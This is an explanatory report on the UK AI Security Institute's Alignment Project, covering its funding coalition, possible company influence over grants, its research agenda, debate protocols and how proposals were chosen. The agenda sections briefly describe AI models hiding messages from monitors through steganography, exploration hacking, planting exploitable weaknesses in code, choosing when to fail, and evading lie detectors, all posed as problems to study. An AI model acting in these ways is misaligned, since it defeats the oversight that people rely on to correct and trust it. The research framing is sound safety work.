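| OpenAI, an AI company | February 2026 | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) | Cash |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | February 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors | February 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
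| Sympatico Ventures, a venture capital firm | February 2026 | Undisclosed | Probably investment in start-ups |
| Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit | February 2026 | Undisclosed | Helps to administer OpenAI's grant; any money of its own undisclosed |

Anthropic's entry is partly a guess. At the launch, the government named only AWS as a source of computing credits, but Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that both AWS and Anthropic would supply computing resources. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, described a compute budget with "AWS and other providers". The institute has since added API credits, which pay for the use of an AI company's models over the internet, to the support listed on the project's website. Anthropic sells this access, but so do OpenAI and Microsoft,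 so the credits may not come from Anthropic.

Ministers said that Microsoft had pledged new funding, but National Technology News' *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's AI alignment coalition* described the amount as undisclosed. Microsoft runs one of the largest cloud businesses, so it could have given cloud credits, cash or both. Australia has a separate agreement with Britain on AI safety. The Australian government's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* covers shared information, joint research and testing methods, but doesn't mention money for the Alignment Project.

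Canada's contribution is the best documented. CIFAR offered up to $1 million, presumably in Canadian dollars, which is a little over £500,000. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that CIFAR chose four projects, led from the universities of Toronto and Alberta, and gave each $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The first year costs $660,000. The remaining $340,000 would extend only two of the projects, so CIFAR would need more money to extend all four.

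### From £15 million to £27 million

At the launch, the UK government invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to join the coalition by contributing grants, computing or venture capital. By late November 2025, AISI urgently needed more funders because it had more good proposals than it could afford.

On 27 November Geoffrey Irving (2025), AISI's chief scientist, asked on Bluesky, "Do you want to fund AI alignment research?" He and AISI's alignment team had reviewed more than 800 applications and found about 100 very promising, which left a funding gap of £13–17 million. AISI had planned to give applicants its decisions by 19 November, eight days before the appeal.

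In February the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced £12 million in additional funding, £1 million less than the low end of Irving's range. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million (47%). The other £6.4 million has no published breakdown but presumably came from the other five new members, though existing members may also have increased their contributions.

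The new money nearly closed the funding gap, yet AISI funded only 60 projects. Irving's figures imply a total budget of £28–32 million, or about £300,000 for each of the 100 proposals. The 60 awards averaged about £450,000, and 100 awards of that size would have cost £45 million. Irving may have expected to reject some of the 100 on closer inspection, or the selected projects may have been unusually expensive. Either way, the nearly closed gap does not show that the coalition paid for almost everything AISI had found promising.

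Even the original sum was large for this field. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (and Transformer's main funder), funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project started with the equivalent of $20 million. However, ARIA was already spending £59 million on its own Safeguarded AI programme, more than twice what the whole coalition had raised by February 2026.

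### Cash, credits and investment

Cash is the most flexible kind of support because it can pay for salaries, which take up much of most research teams' budgets, as well as travel, software, office costs and computing. Compute credits can pay only for computing. They are valuable to a team that needs to train hundreds of models to see how often a safeguard fails, but a mathematician trying to prove a theorem about debate between AI systems may have no use for them. Credits also tend to cost the donor less than their face value, because a cloud company values them at the price it charges customers rather than the cost of running the machines.

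Amazon's credits, worth up to £5 million, are probably not part of the headline total. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, a CIFAR announcement (Davidson, 2025), describes a fund of over £15 million and lists the credits among the things it would provide "in addition". AISI also told applicants that it had £15 million to distribute to research proposals and described the compute budget separately. Schmidt Sciences (2025) likewise said that computing would come with the grants.

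This evidence all dates from 2025 and isn't conclusive. The coalition's figures were imprecise. The British government cited "over £15 million", while Schmidt Sciences cited about the same amount as a maximum, "up to $20 million". AISI hasn't explained whether the £27 million includes credits from Amazon or anyone else. The table below shows the total and OpenAI's share of the cash with and without credits included in the £27 million, assuming that Amazon provided the full £5 million in credits and no one else provided any.

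| | Cash | Credits | Total support | OpenAI's share of the cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits on top of the £27 million | £27 million | £5 million | £32 million | 21% |
| Credits within the £27 million | £22 million | £5 million | £27 million | 25% |

Venture capital investors give a start-up money in exchange for a stake in the company, which they hope to sell later at a profit. This can suit a firm that wants to sell a tool for monitoring AI agents, but not a team whose main product is a paper that anyone may use for free. AISI told applicants that non-profits and universities would typically receive grants, and that for-profit companies might receive investment instead.

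The sums on offer to start-ups are unclear. The Safe AI Fund, set up by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, normally starts with $100,000 (McKay, *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*). An online notice, *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, gave a range of $100,000 to $2 million, but its figures may be unreliable because it also named Google DeepMind as a collaborator, which the official lists don't.

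There is little sign that venture capital became an important part of the project. AISI announced 60 grants in February 2026 and mentioned no investments. The government's release that day listed grants, computing and mentorship as the project's forms of support. It omitted the venture capital that the government had advertised in July, although the project's website still offered it.

### How much is British public money

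Three of the backers (AISI, UKRI and ARIA) spend British public money, but none has published its share. AISI told applicants that the original £15 million came from a coalition of partners, so Computer Weekly was probably wrong to call it government funding.

The known contributions give only an upper limit on British taxpayers' share of the £27 million. If Canada's share was part of the £15 million, British bodies supplied at most about £14.5 million. None of the six members that joined in February is a British public body, so if those six supplied all of the additional £12 million, British taxpayers paid at most 54% of the total.

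If AISI or another British body also added money in February, the upper limit rises to about £21 million, which is what remains after subtracting only OpenAI's £5.6 million and Canada's £500,000. The true figure is probably well below that, since Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the other private backers presumably gave something. The published figures are not enough to work out a lower limit.

### One application process, several paymasters

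The Alignment Project seems to be closer to a shared application process than to a single account that every backer pays into, although it is often described as a fund. Researchers applied once, through DSIT's website, and different backers then paid for different projects.

Each grant is made under an agreement between one or more funders and the host organisation, usually the university or non-profit that employs the lead researcher. For projects it funds itself, AISI has a standard contract, the *DSIT-AISI Grant Funding Agreement*. CIFAR funded its four Canadian projects through an existing research programme and counts them among that programme's 16 projects, so their teams belong to both that programme and the Alignment Project.

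The money goes directly to the host, which pays any collaborators elsewhere and is responsible for them. A grant covers all of a project's eligible costs, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*. The standard payment terms are the same as the Challenge Fund's.

Sharing the work this way lets each backer follow its own legal restrictions. The British government, for example, has to follow subsidy law, under which a business may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain grants over three financial years. Private investors don't face that limit. The AI Security Institute warned for-profit applicants that they would have to meet additional terms set by the coalition's members.

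The backer could also affect how long a project lasted. AISI recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project's grants in general, but gave no reason for the difference.

The most likely explanation is the government's financial year, which ends on 31 March. Departments receive annual budgets and can't freely carry unspent money into the next year. A four-month project that began at the start of December 2025 would have finished just as the financial year ended. AISI also accepted that some applicants might need to start in March 2026 "to align with a future financial year". But this explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because a six-month project would have run until the end of May, and when AISI announced the awards in February, less than six weeks of the financial year remained.

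These limits affect what research is possible. A university may need several months to recruit a postdoctoral researcher, and few people would move to another country for a job that lasts until the summer. When applicants raised this problem at AISI's webinar in August 2025, AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment time into their plans. A short grant works better for a team that is already in place, while a two-year grant can pay for someone's entire contract. The first-stage form asked for a timeline but not for a preferred funder, so teams had to propose a length before they knew who might pay.

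Canada's awards are also smaller. Each provides $165,000 (roughly £90,000) a year, about a fifth of the average Alignment Project grant, or two-fifths if CIFAR extends the award for a second year.

### Whether AI companies could steer the research

Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all sell AI products, and AISI tests some of their models. Alignment research can help these companies, for example by producing a cheaper way to train a reliable assistant. It can also hurt them, for example if a team finds that a common training method makes models more likely to deceive users, and this leads regulators to demand expensive changes. A company with a say over grants would have a reason to prefer projects that are likely to help it.

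The selection rules allowed funders to express such preferences. AISI stated in its guidance for applicants that an independent panel would assess the full proposals, and that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Final decisions would take these reviews into account. AISI didn't publish the funders' criteria or say which funders intended to use any.

There are innocent reasons for this rule. CIFAR could fund only Canadian research, a criterion the other backers didn't share. A venture capital firm has to judge whether a start-up will make money, which an academic panel isn't equipped to do. The coalition could hardly have included either without letting members do some scoring of their own. But the rule covered every funder, including the AI companies.

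OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant would pay for more of the projects that had already passed expert review. The company said the grant does not set up a separate way of choosing projects or "influence the existing process".

The dates support this account. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, more than five months before OpenAI announced its grant, so applicants had no obvious reason to write proposals that would please the company. AISI had also set the research priorities and identified the promising proposals before Irving appealed for more money, so OpenAI could at most have chosen among projects that AISI already liked.

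OpenAI probably left the choice of projects to AISI, but this is less certain than its statement suggests. The existing process allowed funders to score proposals, so a company could have scored them without influencing the process, if influencing it means changing it. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by confirming that it had scored no proposals and chosen no projects.

Even a company that chose its own projects might have had little effect on which projects were funded overall. Suppose AISI ranks ten proposals that cost £1 million each, and has £5 million to spend, while a company has £3 million. If the company picks three of the top eight, AISI can fund the other five, so the funded projects are the same eight that AISI would have chosen alone. The company changes the outcome only if it funds the ninth or tenth proposal in place of a higher-ranked one, or leaves money unspent because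 it likes too few of the top eight. The effect could be larger if AISI's short grants were unsuitable for some of the projects the company turned down.

OpenAI's assurance also covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon joined before applications opened, when funders could still influence more of the project. Jack Clark of Anthropic and John Davies of AWS praised the project in the launch release but didn't discuss how their companies would treat proposals. Microsoft doesn't appear to have addressed this publicly either.

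Companies are also connected to the project through its advisory board, which the UK AI Security Institute said would guide the project's direction and research focus. The advisers include Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine, who works at Google DeepMind. Kolter advised the project from its launch, before OpenAI gave it any money. Advisers without such connections may be hard to find because the field is small. For example, Schmidt Sciences has funded research by both Kolter and another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, whose non-profit LawZero won one of the 60 grants.

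The best argument for taking the companies' money is that they can easily afford it and outside research may find problems their own staff miss. OpenAI said it wanted to support ideas that might not fit any one organisation's plans, including work that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. Picking projects that resembled its own research would defeat that purpose.

But the difference in scale gives OpenAI some bargaining power even if it never scores a proposal. DIGIT, a technology news site, called £27 million "a rounding error" next to the sums going into AI development, and noted that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant is less than 0.001% of that valuation, but about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total funding. OpenAI could stop giving without noticing the difference, while AISI would have to replace the money or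 fund about 12 fewer projects of average size. AISI therefore has a reason to keep the company happy when planning any future round.

Funders may also have some control over the publication of results. AISI told applicants that publication rules would depend on the type of project and the source of its money, and advised them to check with the funder before publishing. It said venture-backed projects might face limits on sharing commercially sensitive information. It didn't say whether an AI company that paid for a grant could ask for a delay or changes.

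The February announcements don't identify the funder of any project outside Canada, so nobody outside the coalition can check whether the companies' money went to different subjects from the government's. AISI could make this possible by publishing who funded each project, which members scored proposals, and whether any project was dropped because of a member's own criteria.

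## What research the Alignment Project asked for

When the Alignment Project opened in July 2025, AISI published a research agenda listing the problems it hoped applicants would work on. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, projects had to address at least one of two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. In a launch post, the Alignment Project called the first "AI control" and the second "AI alignment". Control research covers monitoring AI systems, restricting what they can do and testing these measures before a system can cause harm.

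AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that AI safety researchers underrated. It also welcomed ideas that weren't on its list and referred applicants to similar lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the research organisation Redwood Research.

### The disciplines, from most theoretical to most empirical

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has 11 parts, most named after an academic field. They are ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and AISI advised readers to go straight to their own field.

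**Information theory and cryptography.** Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check it for signs of misbehaviour. But a model could in principle hide a message in ordinary-looking text, for example through its choice of synonyms. One problem in UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* is to find the theoretical limit on how much a model can hide this way, and whether paraphrasing the text would remove the hidden message. The strongest known hiding methods usually need longer chains of computation than a language model can perform internally, so it is unclear whether a model could learn them.

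**Complexity theory** studies how much computation a problem requires. Many AI tasks have more than one correct solution. For example, thousands of programs might pass all of a customer's tests, and a misaligned model could choose one with a weakness it can exploit later. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* includes the problem of forcing a model to choose among solutions without regard to any hidden aim. One idea is to accept only solutions whose text produces a particular hash, a short code computed from the text. But the model could reword a harmful solution until its hash matched, so researchers would need to restrict the solution's substance, not just its wording.

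**Economics and game theory.** In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll showed that an employer who doesn't know everything a worker might do can do best with a linear contract, which pays the worker a fixed share of the output. His result assumes that the worker can't do anything ruinous, such as sabotaging the company. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* poses the problem of finding the best arrangement when the worker is an AI system that might do something ruinous.

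**Probabilistic methods.** If a model does something dangerous once in 100 million conversations, a tester who runs a million will probably never see it, but it might happen every day on a popular service. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* covers estimating the likelihood of behaviour too rare to observe directly.

**Learning theory.** Companies often keep training a model after teaching it to behave safely, and the later training can undo some of that safe behaviour. Researchers could try to calculate in advance the fastest rate at which this might happen. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists this as a question on which AISI knew of no earlier work.

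**Reinforcement learning.** A model that learns from the scores its answers receive could prevent training from changing it by never trying its best answer. Researchers call this exploration hacking. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* suggests creating models that do this, so researchers can test ways to detect and prevent it.

**Cognitive science.** The people who rate AI answers for training make mistakes. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* raises the question of whether training would improve if confident ratings counted for more. This could help if confident raters are usually right. It would do less to correct biases that most raters share, because averaging ratings cancels out only errors that differ from person to person.

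**Interpretability.** Researchers in this field study what happens inside a model. Some have built lie detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. UK AISI's *Interpretability* asks whether a detector developed on a weak model still works on a stronger one, and whether it becomes less reliable once developers train a model against it.

The remaining parts cover benchmarks, AI control, and methods for refining trained models and drawing out their abilities. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* describes the benchmark designers' job as turning conceptual problems into tasks with measurable results, such as having people oversee an AI system when they lack time or expertise.

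### Why debate takes up so much of the agenda

Some parts of the agenda are much more detailed than others. AISI warned applicants not to read this as a ranking, because the level of detail mostly reflected what its own teams and their collaborators had worked on. It gave the example of the large number of questions about scalable oversight, especially debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge.

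The complexity theory page lists ten problems about improving debate, and the method comes up again under economics, learning theory, reinforcement learning and cognitive science. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, had helped invent debate at OpenAI. Complexity theorists could choose from a list of precise questions, but researchers in some other fields had to do more to define their own projects. AISI hoped to make the other areas as detailed in later versions.

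### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge without help.

1. Two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which system said the most true and useful things.
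5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

For example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to know either fact beforehand, because each system has a reason to mention whatever would hurt the other's case.

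The debate also stays short because the systems discuss only the line of argument on which they think the decision depends. A full comparison of the two places would cover beaches, prices, weather and much else. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would be conceding that Alaska was the wrong answer. After training, a system can answer the question without a debate.

This all depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the best way to win is to be honest. They tested the idea on a small scale with images of handwritten digits. Each debater revealed a few pixels to support its answer, and a simple program acted as the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This result was encouraging, but pixels can't mislead a judge in the way sentences can.

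### What a weak judge can decide

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, with a polynomial-time algorithm in place of the human judge. This means the number of steps the judge takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question of *n* symbols, the judge might take *n*² or *n*³ steps, but not 2ⁿ, which is more than any computer could manage when *n* is 100.

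PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes working out which player would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both played perfectly. Nobody knows a fast way to solve every problem in PSPACE, and most researchers believe none exists.

Irving and colleagues showed that a polynomial-time judge can nonetheless decide any problem in PSPACE by watching a perfectly played debate. Their argument starts with a judge who works alone and can answer only fairly easy questions. If Alice may offer a solution, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. If Bob may then reply, Alice wins when she can make a statement *x* that the judge, *H*, accepts whatever reply *y* Bob gives. In symbols, for a question *q*:

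∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every":

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

By an established theorem, every PSPACE problem can take this form, with a polynomial number of turns and a polynomial-time *H*. A perfect debater finds a winning statement whenever one exists, so the outcome of the debate is the answer to the problem.

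Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice claims 169. She also has to say how many are below 500. If she correctly says 95, she is committed to 74 in the upper half, where there are really 73. Bob points to the upper half, Alice splits it again, and so on. After about ten rounds she has to make a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test that number. For a billion numbers, about 30 rounds would be enough.

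Irving and colleagues described the result as an analogy. They didn't expect any trainable system to solve all of PSPACE, and a human judge makes mistakes that an algorithm doesn't. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which turned out to be a serious problem.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the error, but a real system may detect that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error.

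Beth Barnes discovered this at OpenAI in experiments in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Irving described the experiments in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A dishonest debater could win by making a long, complicated argument whose flaw neither side could find. If the honest debater objected, the dishonest one could ask them to point to the mistake. Barnes had fixed several earlier weaknesses in the rules but had not fixed this one.

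*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is so hard that some encryption relies on the difficulty. Alice nevertheless claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into, say, ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know she is wrong, but Bob can only guess which range to challenge. If he guesses wrongly, Alice can defend a true claim for the rest of the debate.

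One earlier solution, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), ensures that the debater arguing for the right answer has the better expected score even with limited computing power. The drawback, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, is that the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works. The original method was attractive largely because it avoided this.

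### Prover–estimator debate

Researchers at AISI and Google DeepMind developed the newer protocol, which gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, makes an argument. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part of it is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward, which is larger on average the more likely Bob considers her answer.
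2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or says that it is about right. She then divides the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
4. The protocol works out what Bob's new estimates imply for the original question. If they differ from his earlier probability in the direction Alice bet on, she gains. If they differ in the other direction, she loses.
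5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and this verdict settles the final bet.

Whatever one player gains, the other loses. Alice's average payoff from a bet is

stake × direction × (new probability − old probability),

where the direction is +1 if she bet that Bob was too low, −1 if she bet that he was too high and 0 if she didn't bet. If Bob first said 30%, his new estimates imply 80% and Alice bet that he was too low, she gains half the stake. The stakes rise every round, so a Bob who lies early on and tells the truth later loses more than he gained.

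In the debate about the large number, Bob now says that it is almost certainly not prime. When Alice presents her ten ranges, he replies that exactly one of her claims is false, and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. These estimates agree with his first answer, so Alice wins nothing. She then picks a range, which most likely has no factor in it. Bob gave that a 90% chance, so he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides the range into ten again, he will be off by about one point, and his error keeps shrinking. Alice can win much only by finding a range where Bob is badly wrong, and she doesn't know of one.

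### What the protocol assumes

A dishonest Bob could use the same trick against an honest Alice. Suppose the number is prime and all ten of her claims are true. Bob could say that exactly one is false, with a 10% chance for each. His overall answer would be completely wrong, but Alice couldn't point to any estimate that was off by more than 10 percentage points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, so a lower ρ is better.

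Their example is a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two-thirds did, a quarter of those would have to be flawed to remove the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. A proof that fails if any of its ten steps is wrong has a ρ of 10. Over five rounds, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly with ρ⁵, which is about 1,000 for the drug claim and 100,000 for the proof. The method may therefore suit questions with many independent pieces of evidence better than mathematics, where researchers could use a proof checker instead.

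The protocol needs stability to be useful, not to be safe. If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, the protocol may reject the claim, but an honest Bob can still defeat her false arguments. The other main requirements are as follows.

- Alice must be able to answer her own subclaims correctly. An argument built from claims that neither system can assess will fail.
- Bob needs more computing power than Alice. In the proof, his cost grows with 2³*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round and the exponent is 3 times *q*. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten.
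- Training must lead both systems to play well, with Bob adapting to Alice's strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.
- The person's judgements in the last round must be reliable. AISI listed systematic human error as an open problem.

Under the theorem's conditions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is an error tolerance chosen in advance. With a tolerance of 1%, she answers over 95% correctly. But the proof only shows that a good enough Bob exists. The procedure it uses to construct him requires the right answers in advance, so nobody could use it in practice, and ordinary training might not find him.

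The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of the paper's definition of stability. Three computer scientists from Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, who are now co-authors, found the error, and the July 2026 version includes their correction. AISI's agenda had asked outsiders whether the original definition was the right one.

### The case for theory

AISI favoured theory mainly because results from tests of current models may not hold for much more capable ones. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that exploits flaws in the scoring, and a stronger system can find flaws that a weaker one misses. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained only against a fixed opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a stronger player. He also recalled that Sparrow, a DeepMind model, had learned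 to avoid racist answers to factual questions but readily wrote racist poems after its developers trained it to write poetry as well.

A proof can cover systems nobody has built yet, if its assumptions hold for them. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University who advises the project, argued on the UK AI Security Institute's website that provable guarantees are appropriate when a solution must be "robust to optimization pressure". Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at Berkeley and another adviser, made a similar argument about deliberate attacks on AI.

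The alignment team at UK AISI had explained its approach in May 2025. It thought experiments on current models might provide too little assurance, while complete mathematical verification of an AI system might be impossible in practice. It proposed a compromise called an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training process will produce a system with a certain property given enough good data, training time and computing capacity. The team started with honesty, because people could ask an honest system whether a plan was likely to cause harm. It also planned experiments to check whether the theory applied to real models.

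AISI also wanted to bring in people from other fields, which theory made easier. To argue that debate had produced a trustworthy system, a developer would have to show that the debate game rewards correct answers, that the systems learned to play it well, that they will behave similarly once in use, and that being right most of the time is safe enough. A complexity theorist can work on the first of these without knowing how to train a language model. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how AISI split safety arguments this way so that researchers could work on many problems in parallel. The team estimated that the existing problems could occupy about ten times as many theorists as then worked on alignment.

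In August 2025, Irving told users of the proof-checking software Lean that a core theme of the project was to attract more experts in theory and software verification, including newcomers to AI safety (Irving, 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*).

### Whether theory can help in time

Theoretical research is slow, and Irving has said he thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years. The project's grants could last for two years. After that, someone would still have to turn a successful proof into a training method, test it and persuade AI companies to use it.

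The gap between the proofs and real models is also large. AISI acknowledged in May 2025 that it was far from having the guarantees it wanted. It noted in its agenda that nobody had yet tested prover–estimator debate empirically, and that researchers had struggled to show benefits from debates of more than two turns, even with the best models. In the 2026 interview, Irving said models still lost accuracy after a few turns. AI companies have seen experiments work very well for years and, according to Irving, do hardly any theory.

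Irving replies that current models' poor debating is a reason to do theory. People can debate for hours, and a superintelligent system presumably could too, so experiments on systems that fail after a few turns may miss the most important problems. This is a good argument against relying only on current models, but it doesn't show that proofs are the best alternative. Barnes found obfuscated arguments by watching people debate, before theorists had a model of the problem. The agenda called for more experiments of this kind, including a test of prover–estimator debate with human participants, and they may be the quickest way to learn whether its assumptions are realistic.

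He also expects AI to speed up theory more than experiments, because a computer can check a proof, which gives an AI system a clear signal of success. That could shorten the timetable considerably. But checking a proof can't show whether a definition of stability fits the way people argue, or whether a human judge will be reliable. People would still have to settle those questions, partly through experiments.

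The research could be useful even if debate fails. One reader who commented on the alignment team's agenda didn't expect debate to work, but was glad it had led to problems of broader value. Estimating rare behaviour and preventing exploration hacking, for example, would matter for almost any training method. The case is weaker for problems specific to prover–estimator debate, such as reducing how much computation the estimator needs. These problems made up a good part of the complexity theory list.

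Even a proof completed in time would leave some risk. A system that is right 99.9% of the time still makes 1,000 mistakes in a million answers. If the mistakes occur at random, most may be harmless, but AISI warned that a sufficiently advanced model might choose when to fail. AISI asked for ways to limit the damage, such as checking an AI system's proposed actions before it carries them out.

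## How Alignment Project proposals were chosen and contracted

AISI chose the projects in the same two stages as for the Challenge Fund: a short expression of interest, then a full application written with a Research Sponsor's help. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

Maya, an imagined applicant, provides an example. She was a computer science lecturer at a British university who wanted to find out whether a lie detector developed on a small AI model would still work on a larger one. This question came from the interpretability part of the research agenda. She needed £120,000 for one year, mostly to employ a postdoctoral researcher.

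### Eligibility and background checks

Maya applied through DSIT's online portal, where she had to confirm she was eligible before describing her project. The AI Security Institute accepted applications from companies, registered non-profits and institutions, such as Maya's university, that could receive money from their own country's research funding agency.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole length of the grant. One of Maya's PhD students could join the project but couldn't lead it unless the university employed them. The rule presumably also prevented a postdoc from leading if their contract would end before the grant did. AISI said independent researchers could still apply, and that it might match them with an organisation to receive the grant. It didn't explain how they would meet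 the employment rule, though the organisation could perhaps have hired them for the project.

AISI then checked that each organisation was legally registered and financially sound, partly with Spotlight, a government tool for vetting grant applicants. Signs of fraud or financial instability would end the application. The checks were probably a formality for a large university, but a young non-profit with little money in the bank was at greater risk of failing them. Finances mattered because AISI planned to pay teams only after they had done the work.

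### The expression of interest

The portal limited Maya's case to 1,200 words. She had 500 to explain the problem, why it mattered, how she would solve it and what was new about her approach, another 500 for her timetable and the results she would deliver, and 200 to justify her budget. She could also list five earlier publications or other outputs by her team.

AISI judged these short applications on five criteria. The last column shows how Maya might have met them.

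| Criterion | What AISI looked for | Maya's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the project's aims | Developers need to know whether they can trust an old detector on a new model |
| Feasibility | Clear methods that are realistic for the time and budget | She can run the experiments on models that anyone may download |
| Innovation | More than a small improvement on existing work | She has a new way of adapting a detector to a larger model |
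| Actionability | Tangible results, and a plan for getting people to use them | She will release software that AI companies can try on their own models |
| Team | Expertise, a good track record and a reasonable budget | She has published on interpretability before |

A proposal had to pass all five, so a strong idea with an impossible timetable should have failed. It is unclear how strictly AISI applied this rule, because it told applicants at its August webinar that it would evaluate the short applications "holistically".

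Some of the criteria fitted awkwardly with the project's aims. AISI wanted more theory, but a proof about idealised AI systems is harder to call actionable because it may be many years from practical use. AISI did say it had no preference between immediate and long-term effects. It also wanted people who had never worked on alignment, but warned career changers that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. It seems to have accepted a strong record in another discipline, since the winners included prominent economists at Yale and MIT.

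### From 800 applications to 60 awards

The UK AI Security Institute published the totals for each stage but not the exact number of applications, so the percentages of all applications are slightly too high.

| | Number | Share of all applications | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries | 100% | |
| Shortlisted | 101 | 13% | 13% |
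| Funded | 60, in 8 countries | 7.5% | 59% |

The drop from 42 countries to eight is large, but many of the other 34 may have sent only a few applications. AISI hasn't said how many came from each country.

The Alignment Project's overall success rate was close to that of the Systemic Safety Grants, which had turned down about three-quarters of the remaining applicants at each stage. The Alignment Project rejected seven out of eight at the start and then funded most of the rest. This saved applicants a lot of work, because few teams wrote a full proposal without getting a grant.

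The drawback is that so much depended on the first reading. AISI planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September 2025, a week after the deadline, which left five working days to read almost a million words. The reviewers were the Research Sponsors who would later help the shortlisted teams. AISI's advert for a Strategy & Operations Manager, published in the following months, put the alignment team at 16 people. If all 16 had read applications and each application had a single reader, each person would have had to read ten a day for the whole week. That is possible for specialists who know the field, but it leaves little time for an unfamiliar idea from economics or cryptography.

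The actual workload may have been lighter. Researchers from other AISI teams could have helped, reviewers could have started on early applications before the deadline, and AISI may have missed its target date. For comparison, more than 150 outside reviewers split the first-stage reviews for the Systemic Safety Grants, which had fewer than half as many applications.

AISI told applicants in advance that unsuccessful ones would get no individual feedback. The roughly 700 teams turned down at the first stage could revise their proposals for a future round, but without being told why they were rejected.

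### Revising the proposal and the budget

AISI matched each shortlisted team with a sponsor who knew its subject. Over about four weeks, Maya's sponsor could comment on her aims, methods, risks and costs. AISI later said that this stage helped teams sharpen their "theory of change", their account of how the research would lead to safer AI. For example, the sponsor might have asked Maya to check whether her detector still worked after someone had trained the larger model to fool it, because a developer would need to know that before relying on the detector.

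Maya also had to replace her 200-word budget with a detailed one, which might have looked like this.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Postdoctoral researcher: salary, pension and employer's taxes | £62,000 |
| Part of Maya's own salary | £18,000 |
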